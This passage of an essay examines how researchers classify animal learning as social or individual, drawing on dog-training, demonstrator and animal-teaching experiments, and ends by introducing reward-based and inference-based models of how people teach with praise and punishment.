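| Opened the door five times in a row within 30 minutes | 19 of 20 | 12 of 18 |
| Jumped five times in a row within 30 minutes | 14 of 20 | 7 of 18 |
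| Next day, did the action on hearing the word in a different place | 11 of 14 | 1 of 11 |
| Next day, did the action on hearing the word in the training place | 14 of 14 | 8 of 11 |

The differences for opening the door and for the unfamiliar place were statistically significant, and the other two were not. Among the pairs that succeeded, those using "Do as I do" were faster with both actions.

Fugazza and Miklósi conclude that demonstration improves both dogs' memory of an action and their ability to perform it elsewhere. They think that a dog that has watched its owner forms a mental representation of the action, which it can use when nothing around it serves as a reminder. The figures support the conclusion about performing the action elsewhere better than the one about memory. Ten of the 11 clicker dogs failed in the new place, but eight of the 11 then performed the action in the old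 one, so most of them remembered it but had trouble carrying it over to a new place.

Owners had chosen their training method before the study, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though professional trainers would presumably have the advantage. The 30 minutes also exclude the time needed to teach a dog the copying rule, which was ten weeks for Philip. Fugazza wrote the book that brought "Do as I do" to dog trainers, so a replication by somebody with no stake in the method would be useful.

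Perhaps the oddest result came from the seven dogs that had learned to jump by demonstration and whose owners went on to the second stage. Two of them would not jump on the verbal command alone. Fugazza and Miklósi suggest that seeing the owner jump had only triggered a jump these dogs were already inclined to make. If so, the two dogs passed the first test without learning to jump from their owners. The persistence criterion (whether the effect remains when the other individual is gone) is meant for such cases, and these dogs' jumping fails it even though the method used to train them is called social learning.

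### Why researchers call clicker training individual

According to the 2015 paper, clicker training "relies on individual learning". The dog learns "gradually and individually, by trial and errors", and the trainer mainly has to click at the right moment and then give the food. Fugazza and Miklósi say that dog training in general had until recently relied mainly on non-social forms of associative learning.

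Chiandetti and colleagues also put shaping among methods based on individual learning. In *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century*, Hall, Johnston and colleagues (2021) list Pavlovian conditioning, operant conditioning and social learning as three separate ways dogs learn, and discuss the training of detection and assistance dogs mostly under operant conditioning. Robert Young's review of what comparative psychology has done for animal trainers lists the use of social models among the field's new methods, which implies that ordinary training, with a person but no model, is a different method.

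None of these authors argues for the classification at any length, but Fugazza and Miklósi come close to giving a reason. They contrast "Do as I do", in which the dog both sees and carries out the action, with training that relies only on individual learning, which they describe as "only producing the action". This is the response criterion, which classifies learning by who first performed the action the learner acquires. By this criterion they are right, since no one slides the cabinet door open in front of the clicker-trained dogs.

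Fugazza and Miklósi's other descriptions of clicker training don't distinguish it from "Do as I do". They call clicker training operant conditioning, but they also say that trainers use operant conditioning to teach the matching rule, which is the first stage of "Do as I do". If operant conditioning made learning individual, that stage would be individual too. Reward doesn't distinguish the methods either, because dogs in both groups could earn food throughout the 2015 experiment. Only the "Do as I do" dogs also got demonstrations.

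Like Miller and Dollard's rats, the dogs learn from reward to use another individual's behaviour as a cue, but their rule also covers actions that were not in their training.

The term "individual learning" is used for more than trial and error. Along with shaping, in which the dog has to find the answer for itself, Chiandetti and colleagues include "modelling", in which the trainer coaxes the dog's body into position, and "luring", in which the dog follows a treat. In both modelling and luring, the trainer gets the dog into the right position before rewarding it, so the dog has little to discover. If these methods still count as individual learning, then "individual" seems to mean only that no one has demonstrated the action.

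The trainer also does much more than click on time. Fugazza and Miklósi note that shaping follows a plan that breaks a complex action into simpler steps. The trainer chooses the final action and the steps, and judges whether each attempt is good enough. In Chiandetti's experiment, a dog that nosed the bread box open got its food from the trainer, not from the box. What the dog learned depended on what the trainer wanted, so clicker training and "Do as I do" belong in the same category under the source criterion.

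Heyes's 1994 definition, read literally, doesn't separate the two kinds of training either, because it includes interaction as well as observation, and a clicker-trained dog interacts with its trainer every few seconds. The definition may never have been meant to cover handlers, but then the definition people work with is narrower than the one they cite.

Dzik, Gutierrez-Torres and colleagues (2023), in *I Look at You to Learn!*, show how a definition of social learning that includes interaction gets narrowed to learning from a demonstrator. They give Heyes's definition and add in the same sentence that people commonly call the other individual a demonstrator. They then say that social learning spares the learner the disadvantages of learning directly. Neither point fits clicker training, where the trainer demonstrates nothing and the dog has to go through all its unrewarded attempts.

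Other authors use definitions that exclude handlers. *In what sense are dogs special?*, a review of dog cognition, defines social learning as learning a new behaviour more quickly after seeing a demonstrator perform it. Kubinyi and colleagues require that the learner's behaviour come to resemble the demonstrator's. A dog taught to nose a bread box by a trainer who never does so herself could not meet that condition.

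Hall and colleagues' definition of social learning fits handlers best, perhaps unintentionally. They define it as a family of processes in which "information from other social agents influences the learning process". A click is information from a social agent, and the dog's learning depends on it. But their examples are of animals drawing each other's attention to things or imitating each other, and they keep the handler's rewards under operant conditioning. None of these authors explicitly classes clicker training as social.

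### What a dog learns with nobody there

The narrow usage does little harm for researchers studying whether dogs imitate. They need to compare dogs that have seen an action with dogs that haven't, and what else a person did for the second group matters less. The usage becomes misleading when someone reads the results as a comparison between learning socially and learning alone, because no dog in the 2015 experiment learned alone. The results show that demonstration and reward together worked better than a person's reward on its own, for some actions and with these owners.

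Kubinyi and colleagues describe a better test of learning alone, in which dogs had to get round a V-shaped wire fence to reach a toy or food. Dogs that had no demonstration did not get significantly faster until their sixth attempt, while dogs that had watched a person or another dog walk round the fence were faster by their second. Kubinyi and colleagues also use the term "individual learning", here for the unaided dogs' progress. Miklósi is an author of both papers, so the same laboratory uses the same phrase for a dog finding its own way round a fence and for a dog whose trainer approves or ignores its every move.

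In model-rival training, the dog only watches. One person names an object and hands it to a second, who names it and hands it back, while the animal gets nothing. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg used this method with a grey parrot. According to Kubinyi and colleagues, McKinley and Young found in 2003 that dogs did as well with model-rival training as with operant conditioning, though a later study found that dogs learned an object's name faster when the people kept the interaction simpler. McKinley and Young's study comes closer than the "Do as I do" experiments to comparing watching with reward.

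Finding out what the trainer adds in clicker training would require comparing shaped dogs with dogs that got the same food without a person's involvement. Hall and colleagues describe an experiment that partly does this. Dogs learned to identify the smell of anise by choosing between two bins of pine shavings. For some dogs, the bin that smelled of anise contained food they could reach. For others, neither bin contained food, and an experimenter gave them food as soon as they chose correctly. The second group learned faster. Hall and colleagues suggest that the smell of food in the bin may have interfered with learning about the anise. If so, a machine that dropped the food at the right moment might have worked as well as the experimenter.

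## Trained demonstrators in experiments on animal traditions

Researchers who study animal traditions also train animals with food, but they mostly want to know what other animals learn from the trained one. They put this animal, the demonstrator, with untrained members of its species and watch whether its new behaviour spreads. For comparison, they give the same task to animals without a demonstrator. If the behaviour spreads only with a demonstrator, or faster with one, they conclude that the animals learned it socially.

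Researchers who train the first animal themselves know exactly where a behaviour came from, which observers of wild animals can rarely find out. Yong (2014), in *Scientists Instil New Cultural Traditions in Wild Tits*, recounts how British householders began to find holes in the foil caps of their milk bottles in the 1920s. By the 1950s, every blue tit in the country seemed to know how to get at the cream. The habit was already common when scientists noticed it, so nobody had seen how it started or how one bird picked it up from another.

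Trained demonstrators can also spread skills outdoors. Louis Lefebvre trained some of Montreal's street pigeons to open a box of food, and the skill spread faster among their neighbours than in a population without trained birds.

### Chickadees and tubs of cream

In *Cultural transmission without imitation*, Sherry and Galef (1984) studied milk-bottle opening with black-capped chickadees, North American relatives of the British tits. They trained demonstrators to open small tubs of cream. Thornton describes the conditions and results in *Social Learning Processes*, a lecture for students. Some untrained birds watched a demonstrator open a tub, others had no demonstrator but could feed from a tub that was already open, and the rest watched a cage that held only a closed tub. Birds in the first two groups opened tubs themselves, but those in the third did not.

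The birds that fed from an open tub had no demonstrator, so presumably a person had opened it for them. They still learned to open tubs, so a chickadee doesn't need to see it done. Thornton attributes the spread to local or stimulus enhancement, much as Kendal does for wild birds opening milk bottles. Chickadees have also learned to pierce foil without help, so the third group's failure probably doesn't mean they were incapable of it.

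A person deliberately took the demonstrator's place in Joseph Terkel's work on roof rats, which live on pine seeds in Israeli forests. To reach the seeds efficiently, a rat has to strip the cone's scales from the bottom, following the spiral upwards. Only 6 of 222 adult rats from outside the forests learned this by themselves, while almost all rats raised by mothers that used the method acquired it. Young rats also learned by finishing cones that an experienced rat or a person with pliers had started, and more than 70% acquired the method this way.

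By the contact criterion (whether another individual or its products influenced the learning), these rats learned socially from a person, though their reward for stripping a cone correctly was the seeds and did not come from that person.

### Tortoises and a fence

Red-footed tortoises are a harder test because they live mostly alone. Kendal cites an experiment by Wilkinson and colleagues (2010) as evidence that solitary species can learn socially. Each tortoise had to go round a fence to reach food. None of the four tortoises that tried without a demonstrator succeeded, but all four that had watched a trained tortoise did.

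The groups were tiny, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If watching made no difference, and four of the eight tortoises were going to succeed anyway, all four would have been in the watching group only about one time in 70. It is less clear what the tortoises learned. They may have learned the route, or only that walking away from visible food can be a way to get it.

### Groups seeded with different methods

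To find out whether animals learn a particular method from a demonstrator, researchers can give two groups the same task and train each group's demonstrator to do it differently. Kendal describes a well-known chimpanzee experiment of this kind that Whiten and colleagues published in 2005. Chimpanzees could get food out of an apparatus by a "lift" method or a "poke" method. The researchers taught one chimpanzee from each of two groups a different method, then returned both to their groups. Most of the others took up the method their own group's demonstrator had been taught. In a third group, which had no trained member, no chimpanzee learned to get the food.

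As with the budgerigars that opened a dish with beak or feet, drawing attention to the task could not by itself explain the difference between the groups. Kendal says researchers may claim imitation on this kind of evidence, although she calls imitation the most contentious social learning process. On an older view, chimpanzees emulate, meaning they learn about the results of another's actions and find their own way to produce them. Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues (2009) argue in *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee* that their studies cast doubt on this view.

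Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in bumblebees, reported in *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*. They made a box that bees could open in two ways and put a demonstrator trained in one of them into some colonies. The other bees in those colonies learned the method they saw and kept preferring it even after they discovered the alternative. Some bees in colonies without a demonstrator also opened boxes, but they were significantly less proficient.

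The method that became a group's tradition depended on which one the researchers had taught its demonstrator. If they had swapped the two methods, the traditions would presumably have swapped too. By the source criterion (whether what is learned depends on what another individual knows or prefers), the untrained animals learned from the demonstrator, and the demonstrator had learned from the researchers.

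### A box that bees did not open alone

In all the experiments so far, except perhaps the one with tortoises, a lucky or persistent animal might have found the solution for itself. Boyd and Richerson (1996) argued that, with few exceptions, animal social learning spreads behaviours that individuals could have learned on their own, while human culture builds up skills that no individual could learn alone.

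Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, challenged this view with a harder box. A drop of sugar solution sat under a transparent lid, which a bee could turn by pushing a red tab. A blue tab blocked the red one, so the bee first had to push the blue tab aside without reward. Bridges and colleagues expected a lone bee to have great difficulty connecting this first push with the later sugar.

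The researchers gave three bee colonies boxes but no demonstrator. Each day these bees could feed from open boxes for half an hour, then had three hours with closed ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers paired 15 untrained bees, one at a time, with a trained demonstrator.

| Bees | Time with closed boxes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two colonies with no demonstrator | 36 hours over 12 days | No box opened |
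| One colony with no demonstrator | 72 hours over 24 days | No box opened |
| Ten bees with a "squeezing" demonstrator | At most 13.3 hours | Five learned |
| Five bees with a "staggered-pushing" demonstrator | At most 13.3 hours | None learned |

In the colonies without a demonstrator, one bee pushed a blue tab all the way, but no bee got any further. The five successful observers meet the persistence criterion because they opened the box when they were alone and it contained no sugar. Only two of them reached the researchers' standard of proficiency, which was opening ten or more boxes in later sessions alone.

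The demonstrators got through the box in two ways. Staggered pushers pushed the blue tab, walked or flew round, and then pushed the red one. Squeezers forced their way between the tabs in a single movement, which brought the first push closer to the sugar. Observers often followed just behind, so a bee following a squeezer made nearly the same movements. Successful observers followed for about 35 seconds a session and unsuccessful ones for about 16, though with so few bees the difference was not quite significant.

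All the successful observers used squeezing when they passed the test. Bridges and colleagues say these bees seemed to acquire their demonstrator's technique, but no bee learned from a staggered pusher, so there is nothing to compare them with. Squeezing may be the only technique a bumblebee can learn from a demonstrator.

Bridges and colleagues grant that one bee in a million might solve the box, but they note that bumblebees in an earlier study foraged for only about eight days on average, so the longest comparison lasted far longer than the time most bees would have for attempting it.

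### How the demonstrators learned

The researchers had trouble teaching the demonstrators. Bees readily learned to push the red tab for sugar, but they would not touch the blue one. They pushed at the blocked red tab over and over and then gave up.

The researchers solved this by putting a second drop of sugar under the blue tab. Once the bees were pushing the tab, the researchers gradually withdrew this drop and put more sugar under the red tab. If the change was too abrupt, the bees stopped opening boxes. The researchers often had to coax reluctant bees back with boxes that were already open. Training took about two days per bee, compared with several hours for the box in the 2023 study.

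This is close to the shaping that dog trainers use, because the bees' trainers rewarded a step towards the full behaviour and then stopped rewarding it. They rewarded the bees for opening the box but apparently let them open it in their own way. The bees came up with squeezing themselves, and it was the only technique that spread.

### Training as a stand-in for innovation

Thornton lists two ingredients of a tradition, innovation (coming up with a behaviour) and transmission (others learning it). In these experiments, human training takes the place of innovation, and the researchers measure transmission. Lucy Aplin and colleagues, for example, trained great tits and released them among wild ones. Thornton accordingly describes this as the spread of "foraging innovations", although people had taught the first birds.

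Simon Reader and Kevin Laland have defined innovation as any process that results in new or modified learned behaviour and introduces it into a population. This definition is broad enough to include a person training a demonstrator with sugar. But people usually contrast innovation with social learning, so anyone who counts the training as innovation seems to imply that the demonstrator learned asocially.

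I don't think the researchers mean to imply this.

Researchers studying how a behaviour spreads need a demonstrator that performs it reliably. Training one saves them from waiting for an animal to find the solution by luck, and lets them choose which method to introduce. It makes no difference to the observers how the demonstrator learned. In the 2023 experiments, training mainly saved time, since 13 bees in two colonies without a demonstrator learned to open the box.

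The 2024 experiment is a harder case because its training stands in for an innovation that nobody has seen a bee make. Bridges and colleagues conclude that bumblebees probably can't learn two-step opening through individual learning. But six of their nine demonstrators had never been paired with a trained bee, and they learned it by trying things and getting sugar. Either that was individual learning, which can then produce the behaviour at least when the rewards come in the right order, or the experimenters' part in the training disqualifies it.

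The conclusion can hold however the demonstrators' learning is classified, if it is about what bees can discover when they face the finished box, with no sugar under the blue tab. A bee might have learned the same thing, with no person involved, from a flower that happened to offer nectar at both steps and then slowly ran dry at the first. The difference is that the experimenters withdrew the sugar because they wanted the bee to end up opening the box without it.

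### Galef and Laland on what keeps a tradition going

Galef (1995), in *Why behaviour patterns that animals learn socially are locally adaptive*, argued that whether an animal keeps performing a behaviour it learned from a demonstrator depends on the results the animal itself gets. He was responding to mathematical models which implied that animal traditions are often badly suited to local conditions. Galef thought this was factually wrong and blamed the models' assumption that rewards and punishments do not affect how often an animal performs what it has learned socially.

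Galef proposed dividing the process in two, following a model of conditioning by Staddon and Simmelhag. Social interaction makes a new behaviour more likely to enter an animal's repertoire. The consequences of the behaviour then determine whether the animal keeps doing it. Galef thought this division helped to explain why some traditions last longer than others.

Pigeons illustrate the second half of his argument. Giraldeau and Lefebvre found that pigeons that had learned from others to pull the stopper out of a tube of seed stopped doing so when enough other birds were pulling stoppers, and stole the seed instead. When there were fewer birds to steal from, they went back to pulling stoppers. They had learned the skill socially, but whether they used it depended on how much food it got them.

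Laland questioned whether social learning is always locally adaptive, and Galef answered him in *The adaptive value of social learning* (1996). Laland and Williams then supported Laland's doubts with an experiment in *Social transmission of maladaptive information in the guppy* (1998). They trained small groups of guppies to swim to a feeder by either a short route or a long one that took more energy, then gradually replaced the trained fish with untrained ones. Three days after the last trained fish was removed, the route the untrained fish took still depended strongly on which one the founders had learned. Untrained fish that had swum with long-route founders were also slower to learn the short route than fish that foraged alone.

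The result counts against a simple version of Galef's argument, in which a better alternative quickly displaces a worse habit, but it is weaker evidence against the argument as he stated it. The fish were still rewarded with food for taking the long route, they eventually learned the short one, and three days is a short time for a tradition to last.

Laland has since explained the guppies' behaviour by the reward of staying with the shoal. A guppy in a shoal is safer from predators, so a fish that leaves the others to try a shorter route gives up some protection. The long route makes more sense when company counts as a reward alongside food. This explanation brings Laland quite close to Galef, since consequences still maintain the behaviour, although other animals can supply some of them. The two disagree mainly about whether those consequences favour the best way of getting food.

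The people in these experiments also supply rewards, though their role is easy to miss. They refill the boxes and tubs, but any animal that opens one gets the food, whatever technique it uses. An animal that learns by watching can therefore keep up the behaviour without a trainer. A trick that earns a dog a biscuit only when its handler approves would be much harder to spread through trained demonstrators, because other dogs could copy it perfectly and get nothing.

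## Cowbirds, hens and meerkats that shape what others learn

Some animals influence what others learn without demonstrating the behaviour, much as dog trainers do without performing the tricks themselves. A female cowbird responds to some of a male's songs and not to others, and the male comes to favour the songs that get a response. An adult meerkat removes a scorpion's sting and gives the scorpion to a pup to practise on. Biologists mostly discuss such cases when asking whether animals teach.

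### What counts as teaching

Older definitions of teaching required the teacher to intend to educate, which in practice limited teaching to humans because it is hard to find out what other animals intend. In *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?* (1992), Tim Caro and Marc Hauser replaced this requirement with conditions an observer can check. Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues adopt their definition with one caveat in *Lessons from animal teaching* (2008).

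Under the definition, a teacher must change its behaviour only when a naive individual is present, so an animal that behaves as usual while a youngster watches is not teaching. Hoppitt and colleagues apply this condition fairly generously. They consider the honeybee's waggle dance, which indicates where food is, a strong case of teaching, even though bees sometimes perform it when no other bees are on the dance floor. They reason that bees dance only where other workers would normally see them.

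Teaching must also disadvantage the teacher, or at least bring it no immediate benefit. *Temnothorax* ants that know where food is will lead a nest-mate to it at a pace the follower can match, which takes them about four times as long as going alone. This condition should exclude behaviour that serves some other purpose, but it does so imperfectly. Parents that feed their young meet this condition, and the young may learn to prefer the food they get, but the parents may only be keeping them alive. If a behaviour would benefit the supposed teacher even if nobody learned anything, Hoppitt and colleagues therefore want evidence that natural selection has modified it to promote learning.

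Under the definition of teaching that biologists commonly use, the teacher's behaviour must also encourage or punish what the pupil does, give the pupil experience, or set it an example. Only setting an example requires the teacher to perform the action that the pupil learns, so the definition allows for a teacher who just rewards and punishes.

Finally, the pupil must learn something earlier, faster or more efficiently than it otherwise would, or something it would never have learned. This is hard to show, because young animals get better at most things as they grow. Alex Thornton and Nichola Raihani reviewed 60 studies for *The evolution of teaching* (2008) and found strong evidence of such learning in only four.

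Caro and Hauser do not require the teacher to notice changes in the pupil's skills or to have any idea of what the pupil knows, and they argue that natural selection could favour guided instruction without either. They sorted the reported cases into opportunity teaching, in which adults give their offspring chances to practise a skill, and coaching, in which adults encourage or punish what the young do. Their most convincing examples were domestic cats and cheetahs, whose mothers bring prey back dead, disabled or intact depending on the age of their young, though neither case on its own clearly met every condition.

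Some researchers, including Byrne and Rapaport (2011), think the definition excludes too much. Thornton and McAuliffe replied to them in *Teaching can teach us a lot* (2012). Michelle Ann Kline, who studies human evolution, traces such disputes to deep theoretical differences between fields. Hoppitt and colleagues concede that the definition will miss cases where an animal benefits immediately from a behaviour that also teaches.

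### Separating the learner's part from the teacher's

Researchers had usually listed teaching as a social learning process, alongside local enhancement and imitation. Hoppitt and colleagues think this mixes two kinds of description. Terms like local enhancement describe what happens in the learner, while "teaching" describes what the other animal does, so a full description of a case needs both.

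A naive guppy that follows informed fish to food learns where the food is through local enhancement, and so does an ant that follows a leader. The informed fish are just going to eat, whereas the leading ant slows down so that it can be followed. Only the ant is teaching, but Hoppitt and colleagues say the two kinds of case are identical from the pupil's side. They call the fish's influence "inadvertent", meaning only that the behaviour is not adapted to passing on knowledge or skills. The ant's teaching doesn't have to be intentional.

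Caro and Hauser's two categories fit this scheme, but there were no common terms for their inadvertent counterparts. Hoppitt and colleagues supplied "inadvertent coaching" and "opportunity providing". These are the two rows of their scheme, with their examples:

| What happens to the learner | Inadvertent | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching | Another animal's response happens to encourage or discourage what the learner does. Female cowbirds stroke their wings at songs they prefer. | Another animal's response functions to encourage or discourage what the learner does. Mother hens attract chicks away from food they perceive as unpalatable. |
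| Opportunity providing | The products of another animal's behaviour happen to give the learner a chance at operant learning that it would seldom get otherwise. Black rat pups steal partly stripped pinecones from their mothers. | Another animal's behaviour functions to give the learner such a chance. Adult meerkats give pups dead, disabled or live scorpions, depending on the pups' age. |

Heyes lists operant learning as a category of asocial learning, but here it appears in a table of social learning processes. Under the table's inadvertent column, another individual can also count as a coach without aiming to change what the learner does.

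### A wing stroke about a second long

Cowbirds lay their eggs in other species' nests, so young males grow up without cowbird parents to learn songs from. Meredith West and Andrew King wanted to know how they learn to sing. West recalls in an interview (Sridhar 2020, *Revisiting West and King 1988*) that males from North Carolina did not develop normal song if they grew up with females from Texas, where cowbirds sing a different dialect. This was puzzling, because most theories held that birds learn songs by imitation, and female cowbirds don't sing.

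West and King videotaped male and female cowbirds living together in soundproofed chambers, usually one male with two females. They recorded for about two hours each morning throughout the spring. In March 1987, when they slowed the tape down, they noticed that females sometimes responded to a song with a wing movement that lasted only about a second. They had been unable to see it live. Males reacted strongly to it, and West remembers one male more or less jumping off the perch.

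West and King could also measure how good a song was without relying on the wing stroke. Females adopt a mating posture when they hear a song they like, so West and King could play recordings to them and see which songs produced it. The songs that had drawn wing strokes were especially effective, so a male who sang more of them would end up with songs that females prefer.

Hoppitt and colleagues say that the wing stroke encourages the male to perform the song, and that females "inadvertently shape male behaviour". The wing stroke works roughly like a clicker in dog training, except that the female is courting the male rather than training him. The evidence for this is good but somewhat indirect. Males' songs change depending on which birds they live with, and females respond to better songs, but other aspects of living with those females could also have contributed to the change. A more direct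 test would be to give a male wing strokes for songs that an experimenter picked, perhaps poor ones, and see whether he sang those more. West mentions that other researchers have since tried using the wing stroke as a reinforcer.

By the response criterion, which classifies learning by who first performed the action, the male learns asocially, because the female has no song for him to copy. By the source criterion, which classifies it by whether what he learns depends on what another individual knows or prefers, he learns socially. The Texas females come close to providing the test this criterion calls for, since males judged by different females developed different songs. West says other researchers took a couple of years to absorb the finding. They did so when Peter Marler, a leading birdsong researcher, included it in his own theory as "action-based learning", a name that describes only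 the male's part.

West's main reservation is about the chambers, which forced together birds that would normally live in flocks and choose their own company. She and King later moved to large aviaries, one of them as long as a football field. Their earlier work had suggested that females' song preferences were innate, but in flocks these preferences changed, apparently because females watched which songs made other females stroke their wings. So the females who shape a male's song may have learned from each other what to reward.

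### Hens and chicks that eat the wrong food

When a hen finds food, she calls to her chicks and pecks at it, which draws them over to feed. Nicol and Pope (1996), in *The maternal feeding display of domestic hens*, start from essentially Caro and Hauser's definition of teaching and report that this display is sensitive to "perceived chick error". According to Hoppitt and colleagues, the hen calls more intensely when her chicks eat unpalatable food, which draws them away from it. Nicol (2006), in *How animals learn from each other*, also says that the display both attracts chicks to good items and redirects them from harmful ones.

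A hen can respond only to what she perceives as a mistake, so one with wrong ideas about food would presumably mislead her chicks. Hoppitt and colleagues note that chicks pick up arbitrary food preferences from their mothers. The source criterion is therefore as easy to apply to chicks as to cowbirds, since a hen's tastes affect what her chicks learn to eat.

The hen is a less clear case of coaching than the cowbird. She makes a different place more attractive to her chicks rather than punishing bad pecks or rewarding good ones. *Influences of Maternal Care on Chicken Welfare*, a review, says that very young chicks peck at food and other objects indiscriminately, that what happens after they swallow has little effect on their pecking, and that they learn little by conventional trial and error. It also describes a study by Wauters and Richard-Yris in which chicks fed more after a display,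 mostly from the same source as the hen, and kept feeding after it ended. This sounds more like local enhancement than coaching, and the review names local enhancement as a possible explanation. Hoppitt and colleagues suggest that the display evolved by exaggerating the pecking that chicks already find attractive.

The hen may not be teaching either. Hoppitt and colleagues rate the evidence that she changes her behaviour for her chicks as strong, but the evidence that she loses anything by doing so and that the chicks learn from it as weak. The display might exist because it stops chicks from poisoning themselves at that moment. Any lasting lesson about food would then be a by-product, and the hen would be influencing what her chicks learn inadvertently, as the cowbirds do.

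### Practising on pinecones and scorpions

The black rats in the table are the roof rats from Joseph Terkel's pinecone experiments. Pups raised by a foster mother that strips cones learn to do it too, so they don't simply inherit the skill. Adults can also learn if they are given a series of cones, each with fewer scales already removed than the one before. Hoppitt and colleagues describe this as learning the task backward.

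The series resembles a trainer shaping a dog's behaviour, since each cone requires a little more of the rat than the last, but nobody judges whether the rat has done well enough. The mother doesn't appear to be trying to teach her pup either, since she wants to eat the seeds it is taking.

Meerkats go further and give their young prey to practise on. They live in groups of three to 40 in dry parts of southern Africa. According to the University of Cambridge's *Wild meerkats school their young*, the dominant pair in each group produces over 80% of the pups. Parents and other group members more than 90 days old help to feed them. Pups eat scorpions and other difficult prey well before they can catch any.

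Thornton and McAuliffe (2006), in *Teaching in Wild Meerkats*, showed that older meerkats, known as helpers, teach pups. They watched 13 groups for more than 2,000 hours over 22 months, the Mail & Guardian reported that year. An adult normally eats its prey at once, but when young pups are about, it usually kills or disables the prey first and takes it to a begging pup. If the prey is a scorpion, the adult often removes the sting. Older pups get more of their prey alive and intact. The helper then stays to watch. It nudges the prey towards a pup that ignores it and fetches back prey that escapes, sometimes disabling it further.

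Helpers probably don't hand over live prey just to save themselves the trouble of killing it. A single bite kills most prey, while watching a pup struggle with a live animal takes much longer. Helpers also give live prey to pups that often lose it.

Thornton and McAuliffe then asked how helpers know what a pup can handle. A pup's begging calls change with age, so they played recordings of older pups' calls to groups with young pups. The adults began to bring live prey, which these pups were too young to handle. When groups with older pups heard young pups' calls, the adults brought a larger proportion of their prey dead. The helpers were apparently going by how old the pups sounded, not how skilled they were. Unlike a dog trainer, who raises the standard when the dog succeeds, a meerkat makes the task harder when the pup sounds older, although it makes small adjustments after seeing how the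 pup copes.

Finally, Thornton and McAuliffe tested whether practice helps. For three days, they gave some pups four live scorpions a day, with the stings removed, and gave those pups' siblings either dead scorpions or the same weight of hard-boiled egg. Afterwards, the pups that had practised handled live scorpions faster and more skilfully than the others. This is better evidence than a comparison of pups that happened to get more or less live prey, because the experimenters decided what each pup got, and all the pups got food.

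The experiment also shows that the scorpions need not come from a meerkat, just as Terkel's rats could learn from cones that a person had started. By the contact criterion (whether another individual or its products influenced the learning), the pups and the rats are social learners whoever supplies the practice material. By the source criterion, the case for calling their learning social is weaker than it is for cowbirds and chicks. A helper affects which prey a pup meets and when, but the scorpion determines which ways of grabbing it work. If helpers had different preferences, pups might become good at handling a different animal, but they would still have to learn a way that worked on it.

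Hoppitt and colleagues explain why meerkats teach and rats apparently don't by comparing the consequences of failure. A rat pup that steals a cone it can't strip loses very little, but a meerkat pup that gets a healthy scorpion too early may lose its meal or get stung. Because teachers lose something by teaching, Hoppitt and colleagues expect teaching to evolve among relatives only when that loss is smaller than the pupil's benefit multiplied by how closely the two are related (Hamilton's rule). Only the benefit beyond what the pupil would have learned anyway should count, and a rat that can steal cones would gain little extra from being taught. Among meerkats, direct benefits to the helpers seem to matter more than kinship, since helpers no longer have to feed a pup that can feed itself.

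The same reasoning led them to expect little teaching among chimpanzees, which feed beside their mothers for years and have plenty of chances to watch. Musgrave and colleagues later reported (2016) that wild chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle supply learners with termite-fishing probes, and they count this as a form of teaching. This behavior would belong in the same cell of the table as that of the meerkats.

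### Whether these learners are social learners

The cowbird, the rat and the meerkat pup all learn by doing something and finding out what happens. Researchers who call clicker training individual learning describe the dog in much the same way. Kendal contrasts social learning with cases where an animal learns "exclusively" from its own experience, with no social cues or guidance, and this contrast offers a way to reconcile the two usages. The meerkat pup learns from its own experience, but its elders have chosen much of that experience.

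Heyes would classify some of these animals differently because her 2012 definition excludes teaching, signalling and communication. If handing over a scorpion counts as teaching, which she describes in terms of communicating information, the meerkat pup's learning would be neither social nor asocial. The rat pup would still be a social learner, even though both animals learn by practising on easier versions of a difficult task.

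The cowbird's wing stroke is harder to classify. Hoppitt and colleagues call it inadvertent because it is not adapted to teaching a male to sing. But a courtship display presumably evolved to communicate something to the male, so Heyes's exclusion of signals might rule it out too. Hoppitt and colleagues' definition of "inadvertent" depends on whether the behaviour evolved to pass on knowledge or skills, while Heyes's depends on whether it evolved or is meant to convey information of any kind. Only the rats' behaviour is clearly classified the same way under both definitions.

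With Heyes's exclusion, whether an animal counts as a social learner also depends on the evolutionary history of another animal's behaviour. If biologists found firm evidence that the hen's display had evolved to teach, chicks would no longer count as social learners, even though nothing new had been discovered about chicks. Under the scheme of Hoppitt and colleagues, chicks would still be social learners and only the hen would be reclassified. This seems more sensible for describing the learner. Heyes's narrower usage suits a different question, how animals extract information that others give off without meaning to.

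The cases she leaves out seem to support her main claim. Kendal and colleagues objected that by excluding teaching she had set aside the learning most likely to need special mechanisms. That may be true of people, but a meerkat pup seems to need only the ability to learn from practice. Any specialisation is in the helpers, which change what they bring in response to begging calls.

A dog handler fits the coaching row, on the teaching side, if teaching can be intended as well as evolved. Hoppitt and colleagues appear to allow this, since their example of teaching by imitation is a human tennis coach demonstrating a shot. A coach who only applauded good shots would belong in an adjacent row of their table, but would still be a teacher, and the player would still be learning socially.

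## People who teach with praise and punishment

A coach's applause could affect a tennis player in two ways. She might enjoy it and repeat whatever brings more of it, or she might take it to mean that the shot was good. Either way, she will probably play the shot again, so it is hard to tell from watching her which has happened.

The psychologist Mark Ho and his colleagues have tried to separate these possibilities. They use the term "evaluative feedback" for rewards and punishments that one individual gives another to change its behaviour, including biscuits, praise, scoldings and electric shocks. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe a two-year-old named Alex whose parents give him sweets for using the toilet. If the sweets work as reinforcement, Alex learns that using the toilet is a good way to get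 sweets, whereas if they work as communication, he infers from them that using the toilet must be correct.

### How a reward-seeker can miss the goal

Ho and colleagues turn each reading into a learner that a computer can simulate. Their reward-maximising learner comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs can learn from rewards. For every action it could take, it estimates the total reward that will follow:

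total for an action = feedback for that action + γ × (best total available from the next position)

The discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner picks the action with the highest total.

Their "action-signalling" learner tries to work out which behaviour the teacher has in mind. It starts with a list of possible target behaviours and a probability for each, then updates the probabilities after every piece of feedback by Bayes' rule:

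new probability of a target ∝ probability of this feedback if that were the target × old probability of the target

This model assumes that teachers tend to reward actions that belong to the target behaviour and punish actions that don't. It does not sum rewards, so a second reward for the same step only increases its confidence that the step is right.

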